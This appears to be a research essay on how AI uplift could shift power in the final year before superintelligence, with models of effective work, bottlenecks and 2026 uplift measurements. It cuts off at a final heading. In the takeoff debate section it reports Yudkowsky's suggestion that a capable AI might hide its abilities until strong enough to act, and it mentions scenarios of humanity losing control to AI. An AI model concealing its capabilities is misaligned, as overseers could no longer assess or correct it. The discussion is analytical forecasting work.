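# Gaining power in the last year before superintelligence: how much depends on AI uplift

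## The argument and what it assumes

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. Many of those who expect it also expect a singularity, a period of extremely fast change that begins once AI rather than people drives research and growth. Takeoff is the passage from AI that helps noticeably with important work to superintelligence. For at least part of the takeoff, people may still set the goals and direct the work while AI multiplies what they get done. AI uplift is the size of that multiplier. At 2x, a person or an organisation does twice as much useful work in the same time. If uplift grows large and reaches some people more than others, who holds power could change in the last twelve months before superintelligence. Power here means the ability to get one's way against others, whether through money, computing hardware,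 force, office or influence.

Suppose two policy institutes each have fifty staff, the same budget and the same access to ministers. At the start of the last year before superintelligence, one rebuilds its work around AI and reaches an uplift of 5x. The other stays at 1x, because its lawyers are cautious or because it cannot pay for the best models. By the end of the year, the second institute has done fifty person-years of work and the first has done the equivalent of 250, or five years' worth of drafting bills, courting donors and training candidates for office. Then the singularity begins, and each institute enters it with whatever it has built by that day. The numbers are invented, and whether anything like them could happen depends on five steps.

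1. AI uplift becomes large before superintelligence.
2. People still direct the work for a while after uplift has become large.
3. Those who get the extra work done can turn it into power.
4. Some actors gain more than others.
5. The gains last into the singularity.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. If uplift stays small until the end, the last year is like any other. Over that year, an institute at 1.2x would gain about ten weeks of work on a rival at 1x, which is useful but far from decisive.

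If uplift instead becomes large but people stop directing the work almost at once, a great deal gets done, but the institutes have no say in what it is for. The AI systems or whoever controls them will decide that, and the question becomes one about control of AI.

Extra work may also fail to turn into power. An organisation that writes five times as many briefing papers still sends them to the same ministers, who have no more time to read them, and elections still fall on their usual dates. It could produce far more work over the year and end with about as much influence as before.

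If both institutes reach 5x, each does far more, and the world might be richer as a result. But power is relative, so equal gains leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

The last step fails if superintelligence wipes out whatever people gained beforehand, and writers disagree about whether this would happen to property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not by default stay in charge of a competitive AI economy, even if they owned the capital when it began. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that starting resources will matter more after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work people do, because people will find it harder to rise far above the resources they start with. Both could be right, since the ranking among humans might stay fixed while humans as a group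 lose control.

### Where the steps come from

The argument seems to have no standard statement; people make its steps separately. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay about rival nations, comes closest. It predicts that countries with a lead in AI will gain great power over the rest, perhaps enough for one of them to disable another's nuclear arsenal with little retaliation. It also predicts that a stable order will form soon after the first superintelligence, or even before it. The essay attributes the nations' gains to having new technology and doesn't consider uplift, meaning how much more work their people get done with it. It also gives odds of about 58 per cent to an outcome in which humanity dies out or loses control, so that no nation keeps what it won. This counts against the argument's fifth step, though the odds are one person's guesses.

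On the third and fourth steps, *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that automation could empower small groups with large AI workforces, and could give one developer a huge advantage if AI research accelerates rapidly. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that early changes could affect who has power when later ones arrive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to care about the period before superintelligence. Aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that does what people want, could solve many problems, but some will come before it exists. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, work only if people start on them early.

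### Three things called uplift

People use "uplift" to mean the speed-up on a task, the rise in a worker's output, or the pace of a whole field. One of these can be several times as large as another.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is the time a worker's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the worker chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value compares the value of what the worker produces with and without AI, so it accounts for the change in tasks.

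An invented example shows how much these can differ. An analyst works eight hours a day and spends two of them writing code. AI makes coding ten times as fast. Her old list of tasks now takes 6.2 hours, so uplift on old tasks is about 1.3x. She still works eight hours, but now spends six of them coding and two on everything else. Without AI, that day's work would have taken her 62 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 7.75x. That does not make her worth nearly eight analysts, because she would never have bothered to write much of the new code when it took ten times as long. If she chooses her tasks sensibly, the value of her work rises by somewhere between 1.3x and 7.75x, depending on how useful the extra code is.

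Real figures show the same sort of gap. METR (2026) surveyed workers about speed and value separately, and ClawdBytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early 2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026), a summary of the results, gives self-reported medians of 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value. METR (2026) calculated in July that an eightfold rise in code output at the AI company Anthropic could go with an uplift of only 2.75x for its researchers. That happens if coding has become at least 23 times as fast while the rest of research has not kept up, so that researchers spend their time on the slow parts. A bottleneck is a part of the work that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole.

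It is even harder to infer the pace of a field from the output of individual workers. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gives two reasons in a reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, an essay on how to measure takeoff. AI progress also depends on new computers and large experiments, so doubling the labour does not double the results. And twice as many researchers cannot do the same work twice as fast, because they get in each other's way. At the other extreme, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI agents automate AI research and compress many years of progress into months.

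The relevant measure of uplift for the two institutes is the value of their output, since task speed overstates their gains. The pace of AI research also matters to them because it determines when superintelligence arrives. The more AI speeds up its own development, the less time everyone else has to use whatever uplift they have.

### The older dispute over takeoff

Long before there was any uplift to measure, people were arguing about whether such a period would exist. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky expected a transition lasting between a few hours and a few years. Christiano argued for a gradual transition in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, and debated Yudkowsky at length in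 late 2021. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. That means growth would average about 19 per cent a year for four years before any year of 100 per cent growth. He reasoned that whoever can build a remarkable thing today could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that this version would still be very useful. He therefore expected AI somewhat short of superintelligence to have already transformed the world. People call this view "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because on this view AI has large effects sooner.

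Yudkowsky disagreed for several reasons. Governments can hold back useful but imperfect technology for years, and he seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Both would keep the effects of progress out of the growth figures even if progress were smooth.

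He also did not think it would be smooth. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, such as having a nuclear bomb. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost no technology, so a modest change in a mind's design can greatly increase what it can do. And an AI that is good at improving AI would speed up the process that Christiano's growth curves describe.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee analogy that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI companies will select hard for usefulness and will pick up any easy improvement on the way. He replied to the last point that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee analogy should not carry much weight, which seems fair, because it shows that jumps in ability are possible but is little guide to how often they happen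 when thousands of engineers are looking for every gain.

Neither man was certain of the extreme version of his view. At the time of the debate, Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. In the reply on measuring takeoff, he raised it to 40 to 50 per cent by his own definition, but almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He put the probability of sudden leaps below 10 per cent.

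A small model of his shows how a slight change in growth can decide whether takeoff counts as slow or fast. It assumes that AI replaces human workers perfectly, that AI output triples every year, and that human output is 1. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from just above 1 to 2 over those four years. A little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grew somewhat faster, takeoff would count as fast, even though the process would be just as smooth.

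World output is a poor guide to the two institutes for the same reason. With AI at about one per cent of the total, the economy looks much as it always did, but a few organisations could already be getting several times as much done as their rivals. Large uplift would show up in growth figures only after it had spread widely, and by then much of the unequal gain might be over. The lack of 19 per cent growth in 2026 is therefore evidence that the four-year doubling has not begun, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone has an advantage.

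### Between a jump and a slow change

If AI goes from modest help to superintelligence in one leap, the two institutes have no amplified year. They do ordinary work until superintelligence arrives, and power goes to whoever has the first such system, or to the system itself. Forethought describes a path like this, called a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AGI arrives in a world much like today's.

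If the change instead took many decades, both institutes would have used AI for most of their existence. The slower one would have copied the faster one's methods and hired away its staff, and legislatures would have had several terms to write rules. Uplift in the last year might be enormous, but that year would not be special, and access to the tools would probably be fairly equal. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives time to adapt as the main difference between a slow takeoff and a fast one.

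The argument therefore depends on a takeoff of intermediate speed, and the usual labels do little to identify that speed. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's definition, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For a question about a single year, it is more useful to call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* covers most of that range, suggesting that AI that improves itself might start a singularity within months, while other feedback loops might take five to 20 years.

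Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff from the growth of computing power, reached an estimate between these. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, reports that he expected about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. This progress would be continuous but very fast. An organisation would have time to put AI to work, and a slower rival might have too little time to catch up. But the estimate comes from a model, and a modest change in its inputs could make takeoff too fast for the organisation to put AI to work or slow enough for the rival to catch up.

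Forethought's "turbocharged economy" is much the same scenario in social terms. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, the number of billionaires and trillionaires grows, and quite different groups may hold power by the time anyone builds AGI. Forethought finds the case for planning mainly around the silent path unconvincing, partly because technologies rarely advance in large jumps and partly because people can adopt a good tool quickly. About a billion people already use chatbots every week, which is decent evidence that weaker systems come into wide use before superintelligence does, but weak evidence that they multiply anyone's output by five.

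Some people in the industry think the decisive period has begun. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly for the future (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Wang has products to sell, and he gave no forecast of uplift. He thinks AI still needs specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation to surpass people in every field. If he is right, people with access to strong models can supply these, and some organisations are much better placed to do so than others.

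## How much AI-assisted work fits into the last year

The institute at 5x did five years' work in one because its uplift stayed at 5x all year. Real uplift would probably rise as better models came out, so an organisation would get more done in the later months than in the earlier ones. Its total can be measured in effective years, where one effective year is the amount of work the same people would do in a year without AI. An organisation that spends six months at 3x and six months at 5x does 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 effective years of work.

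If uplift changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

W = ∫u(t)dt

Here W is the number of effective years, t is time in years, and u(t) is uplift at that time. Suppose uplift grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month, from u₀ at the start of a year to u₁ at the end. The integral then comes to

W = (u₁ − u₀)/ln(u₁/u₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Three invented cases illustrate the formula. They are not forecasts.

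| Uplift at the start | Uplift at the end | Effective years of work in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 2x | 1.6 |
| 2x | 16x | 6.7 |
| 5x | 100x | 31.7 |

An organisation in the top row gains about seven months of extra work, which helps but would not change who runs a country. One in the bottom row does the work of a whole career, 31.7 effective years, in one year. This total is well below 52.5, the average of 5 and 100, because uplift grows exponentially and stays near the low end for most of the year. The first six months contribute only 5.8 effective years, and the last three contribute 17.6. If people stopped directing the work three months before superintelligence, they would lose more than half of the total.

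### Whether a faster takeoff means more work

Uplift climbs more steeply in a faster takeoff, but whether this gives larger gains than a slower takeoff depends on what stays the same between the two.

Suppose an organisation's uplift reaches 64x on the day superintelligence arrives. If uplift has been doubling every two months, it was only 1x a year earlier, and the organisation does 15 effective years of work in the last year. If it has been doubling every twelve months, it was already 32x a year earlier, and the organisation does 46 effective years of work. The slower takeoff gives about three times as much work because uplift is at least 32x all year.

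If uplift instead starts the year at 2x, faster growth gives far more effective years. Doubling every twelve months takes uplift to 4x by the end of the year and gives 2.9 effective years, while doubling every two months takes it to 128x and gives 30.

Fixing the final uplift makes sense if 64x is about the most that AI can do for an organisation that people still run. Fixing the starting uplift suits someone who knows today's uplift and wonders how fast it will grow. Both comparisons assume a full year of work, however much AI progress happens in that year. But a faster takeoff also reaches superintelligence sooner, which leaves people less time to use the uplift. A comparison that accounts for this has to hold the remaining AI progress fixed and let the time vary.

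### Counting progress instead of months

Let D be the number of unaided years left, meaning the time it would take to reach superintelligence if people did all the research without AI. Let a be the speed-up of AI progress, so that when a is 6, one month brings as much progress as six unaided months. Let c, which runs from 0 to D, be the progress made so far in unaided years.

In a short stretch of time dt, progress grows by dc = a dt. So dt = dc/a, and the effective years become

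W = ∫u dt = ∫(u/a)dc, from c = 0 to c = D.

If uplift always equals the speed-up of AI research times some constant k, then u/a = k and

W = kD.

The amount of effective work an organisation can do therefore doesn't depend on the length of the takeoff. Suppose D = 6 and k = 1. If AI makes research six times as fast, the remaining progress takes twelve months, and an organisation with 6x uplift does six effective years of work. If AI makes research 24 times as fast, the remaining progress takes three months, and with 24x uplift the organisation still does six effective years of work. The result also holds if the speed-up changes along the way, as long as uplift changes with it.

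The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same change of variable in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which examines how explosive AI progress could become. He finds the time needed to reach a given level of capability by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is longer where growth is slower. Multiplying each of those times by the uplift available at that level before adding them up gives W. This extends Ord's calculation, which concerns the AI systems themselves and not what people do with them.

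The result also explains the 64x comparison. When uplift equals the speed-up of research, the number of effective years equals the number of years the same progress would take without AI. The last year covers 46 years of progress with slow doubling and 15 with fast doubling, so the slower takeoff has about three times as many effective years.

Speed does matter if u/a changes when research gets faster. With D still at six, the effective years come out as follows.

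| How uplift relates to a | Twelve months (a = 6) | Three months (a = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift stays at 5x | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Uplift is the square root of a | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Uplift equals a | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Uplift is a to the power 1.5 | 14.7 | 29.4 |

Faster AI research increases the total only in the bottom row, where quadrupling its pace multiplies uplift by eight. It therefore helps only if the building of power speeds up by more than AI research does. That condition is hard to meet, because AI companies know their own work best and have strong reason to automate it first.

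Some published forecasts have much the same structure. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed stock of hardware, and then how much AI would speed them up. They start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding of an AI company's best engineer, but faster, and that is cheap enough to run as many copies.

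| Stretch | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at the start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5x to 25x |
| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25x to 250x |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x |

Their simulation gives a median of about one year for the whole progression. The human-only times add up to 118 years, so an institute whose uplift kept pace with AI research would do 118 effective years of work in roughly one calendar year. But people would direct little of that work. In this forecast, elite human scientists still manage large teams of AI agents at the first milestone, and by the second an AI can do the best researcher's job. If human direction ended at the second milestone in every field, only the work between the first two milestones would count,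 and W would be four effective years instead of 118. The point at which people stop leading the work can therefore matter far more than the speed of the takeoff.

These inputs are uncertain. The 80 per cent range for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has since replaced that forecast, assumes less speed-up before coding is fully automatic and gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows less than a year after that point.

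*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more modest picture. Once AI does all AI research, each software improvement lets the same chips do more research, but new ideas also become harder to find. Historical data from three subfields suggest that the first effect could outweigh the second. If it continued to do so by the same margin and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. Those months would contain roughly four to six years of progress at the starting pace, depending on how much of the acceleration came near the end. An organisation with k = 1 would do four to six effective years of work in that time, if anyone were still directing it after AI had taken over the research.

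### Whether other work keeps pace with AI research

The value of k is the ratio of the uplift in other work to the speed-up in AI research, so AI can become very good at research and still add little to the amount of work an organisation can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, and they could accelerate while broad ones lag, for example because data on practical work is scarce. AI research would then speed up more than other work, k would fall, and a faster takeoff would leave less time for AI-assisted work.

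Cunningham and his co-authors treat the clean split as a simplification. They think an acceleration could plausibly extend to many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding. So k may differ a lot between actors. A hacking group finds out within minutes whether its code works. An institute that courts donors gets slower and vaguer feedback, so its work might speed up much less.

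Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between digital and physical work. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both work at AI speed. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up capabilities development relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond. If he is right, k is lower for the people trying to supervise the takeoff than for many of those trying to profit from it.

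Obstacles slow AI research too, which helps everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents came out, though the figure seems to be rising. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of model training, then progress stalls because other parts have not improved.

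An organisation gains the most power when AI is already very useful but is not improving very fast, as in a stall. Suppose AI research falls back to its unaided pace while an institute's existing tools still let it work five times as fast. Each year's worth of unaided progress then takes a full calendar year, in which the institute does five effective years of work, so k in the formula rises to 5.

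The formula also assumes that organisations can use each improvement as it arrives, but they can only use models that a developer has finished and made available to them. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that training a leading new model takes about three months, though fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Suppose an institute starts the year with 2x uplift, and a new model doubles that uplift every three months. The institute spends three months each at 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x, which adds up to 7.5 effective years of work. If the developer instead releases nothing between the 2x model and superintelligence, the institute does two effective years of work, even though progress inside the company could be the same in both cases. Ord warns that self-improvement could make the jumps between releases larger, which would remove the intermediate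 models that outside organisations need.

Ord's paper also gives a reason to distrust any calculation in which W becomes enormous. In an old toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The research is done by AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the fourth year. With k = 1, each would give an organisation another two effective years, so the total amount of work would be infinite. Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each round of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the loop without limit. If a round never took less than a month, the last year would contain at most twelve rounds of improvement,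 however large each one was.

### The parts that stay slow

Uplift in these formulas is uplift on the whole of an organisation's work, but reports about AI often give the speed-up on one task. Amdahl's law, a 1967 result from computer design, converts one into the other:

speed = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that work becomes. Suppose an institute's campaign for a new law normally takes 30 months, with 24 spent on research, drafting and argument and six spent waiting for hearings and votes. AI can speed up only the first 24, so f = 24/30 = 0.8. If AI makes that work ten times as fast (s = 10), it takes 2.4 months and the whole campaign takes 8.4, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI did that work instantly, the campaign would still take six months, so it can be at most five times as fast.

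The opening table would change a great deal if its growing figures were speed-ups on four-fifths of the work and the other fifth stayed at its old pace.

| Growth over the year | Effective years if AI speeds up everything | Effective years if a fifth stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x to 2x | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2x to 16x | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 5x to 100x | 31.7 | 4.1 |

The bottleneck hardly matters at low speed-ups, but it removes almost nine-tenths of the work in the extreme case. It also shrinks the difference between cases, so speed-ups that differ sixfold at the end of the year produce totals that differ by less than half.

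Waiting is only one reason work stays slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, and treats the slow share as the part of a job new enough to need human thought, which adding agents doesn't speed up. The paper contrasts this with Gustafson's law, which comes from the observation that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. For the analyst who codes ten times as fast with AI, Amdahl's law gives the 1.3x uplift on her old tasks and Gustafson's law gives the 7.75x uplift on her new ones.

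Bottlenecks slow AI research too. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding about 100 times as fast would make AI research only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results. The fivefold figure is a judgement, but Amdahl's law gives the same answer if coding takes about 81 per cent of the original time. In the newer model from the AI Futures Project, further gains in coding matter less and less because computing power for experiments runs short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues more generally that lagging tasks take up a growing share of the cost of research until they determine its pace. Similarly, in the campaign example, waiting takes 20 per cent of the original 30 months, 71 per cent of the campaign when AI makes the rest ten times as fast, and 96 per cent when it makes the rest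 100 times as fast.

People may still get a lot done even if uplift has a low ceiling, because AI research runs into bottlenecks too. If both stop at 5x, k is 1 and the remaining six years of progress still give six effective years of work. Uplift matters less if only the institute is stuck at 5x while AI research reaches 50x, because the remaining progress then takes about six weeks and the institute does 0.6 effective years of work.

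More money can speed up some bottlenecks. The economist Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that can shift its budget towards whatever is holding it back. Suppose the slow fifth of the campaign were paid work by lawyers instead of waiting. Once AI did everything else almost for free, the institute could spend its whole budget on lawyers, five times as much as before. If five times as many lawyers finished five times as fast, the campaign would go 25 times as fast, whereas the ceiling is 5x without shifting the budget. With AI at 10x, splitting the budget in the best way raises the campaign's speedup from 3.6x to 4.9x. These figures are optimistic, because large teams spend more time on coordination, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes, and some legal work has to happen in order.

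Even with this freedom, the speed-up is tightly limited when AI covers only part of the work. Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. Jones (2025) calculates in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks they now perform. If they improved this much at only half of those tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast. The limit rises to 4 times if infinitely productive machines also take over a quarter of human researchers' tasks, and to 225 times if they take over 90 per cent. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them.

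These numbers depend on how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones uses the strength that Amdahl's law implies, and an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found roughly the same strength in the median field. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared people's contributions and did not look at machines. Jones also notes that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects the slowest tasks to limit progress much less in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design.

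The limits may also loosen as people change what they work on. Lifland thinks AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs fewer experiments, which is one reason he expects a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. An institute could likewise drop projects that depend on slow hearings and take on ones it can finish at a desk. That would raise its output, but the slow projects may be the ones that give it power.

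### Work that runs on calendar time

Extra money does little when the delay comes from a fixed date or a legal waiting period. Elections, construction and court cases all take calendar time, and a faster takeoff leaves less of it. If an election is held every four years, a randomly timed twelve-month period has a one in four chance of including polling day, and a three-month period has a one in 16 chance. An institute might do six effective years of work in either period, but in the shorter one it will probably not get to use any of it to win votes.

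Construction has a similar problem. Forethought estimates that it takes many months to bring new chip technology into existing factories and start stockpiling the new chips, and years to build new factories. A company that decided to build a factory at the start of the last year would still be building it when the singularity began, while a rival that had started three years earlier might have a working one, even if AI had helped the rival much less. The shorter the takeoff, the more the outcome depends on projects that were already well under way. Similarly, a lawsuit that normally takes 18 months won't help someone who files it with three months left.

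AI could shorten some of these delays. Forethought suggests that a large and rapid improvement in AI software could cut the time needed to print chips. Chan and colleagues point out that developers could improve an existing model repeatedly without waiting for a new training run. Courts could use AI to read evidence and draft rulings. But election dates and notice periods are set by law, and changing them usually takes a slow legal process.

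Chan and colleagues argue that progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them when the evidence warrants it. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to use the last year. With AI at 10x, the institute's campaign for a new law takes 8.4 months, so the institute can start and finish it if the human-led period lasts twelve months. If the period lasts three months, the institute can do just as many effective years of work and still have only a well-drafted bill waiting for a vote.

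## How large AI uplift is in 2026

Most measurements of uplift cover programmers and AI researchers. Most 2026 figures fall between 1x and 4x, and about 2x is a reasonable guess for programmers at the leading AI companies. The lowest figures come from experiments that missed some of the keenest AI users, and the highest come from people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The figures also differ because some describe the time a task takes, while others describe a researcher's total output or the pace of a company's progress.

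### Experiments with software developers

The most reliable way to measure uplift is to randomise which tasks people may use AI for. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), an uplift of about 0.84x (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the developers' mistake still matters because many newer figures rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

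METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks. Among the ten returning developers, AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Among the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. These cuts correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x.

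Both figures are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take ten hours each with or without AI, and the other two are tedious ones that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, an uplift of 1.4x. If she leaves the two tedious tasks out of the trial, it will show no uplift.

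METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR believes that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The results are therefore best read as a lower bound on the speed-up, and a rough one because both intervals include no speed-up at all.

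### What workers report

Surveys include the enthusiasts whom the trials missed, but they measure what people believe. METR's spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, gave medians of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. On one of the value questions, the median worker reported 2x for March 2026, recalled 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

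METR has some reasons to think these answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven people claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Also, only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who care about AI were probably more likely to do so.

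Staff at AI companies give even higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds large gains plausible.

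Outsiders have more reason to be doubtful. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and level of detail of its questions. By October, staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence too, because staff had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

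### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

Thomas Kwa of METR made the July 2026 calculation that gave 2.75x for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Kwa wanted to estimate uplift from something a company can count, so he asked how much more research this increase in code implied.

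He starts with a standard economic formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, R is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and does nothing for the other work, total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

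This formula has a built-in assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa relaxes it with a more general function that has an extra parameter, σ, for how easily one kind of work replaces the other. When σ is near zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is large, they are more like butter and margarine. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time sensibly, then

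U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Nobody outside the company knows g, but M is 8, so the two equations together give both g and U for any chosen σ.

| σ | Speed-up of coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The top row is the case mentioned earlier, in which researchers spend most of their time on the slow parts. In the bottom row, AI has helped less per hour, and the extra code comes partly from researchers spending far more of their day on coding. Uplift is almost the same in both rows, partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to e² (about 7.4).

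The result changes much more if β is wrong, and Kwa says he is quite unsure of β. The simple formula gives 1.9x if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3x if they spent 70 per cent.

Uplift also depends on which code AI speeds up. If AI helps much more with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, than with code that a large experiment depends on, Kwa estimates an uplift between 2.33x and 2.66x. His central estimate is about 2.5x. These figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, his first estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

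The argument is weakest on the value of a line of code, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4x and researcher uplift to roughly 2x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has more than tripled since.

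Others at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush thinks a researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2x, but objects to drawing so much from a single number. He says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6x. Both 1.6x and 2.8x are believable for now. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by checking its own records to see how much of the new code anyone uses.

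### What a year of growth would add

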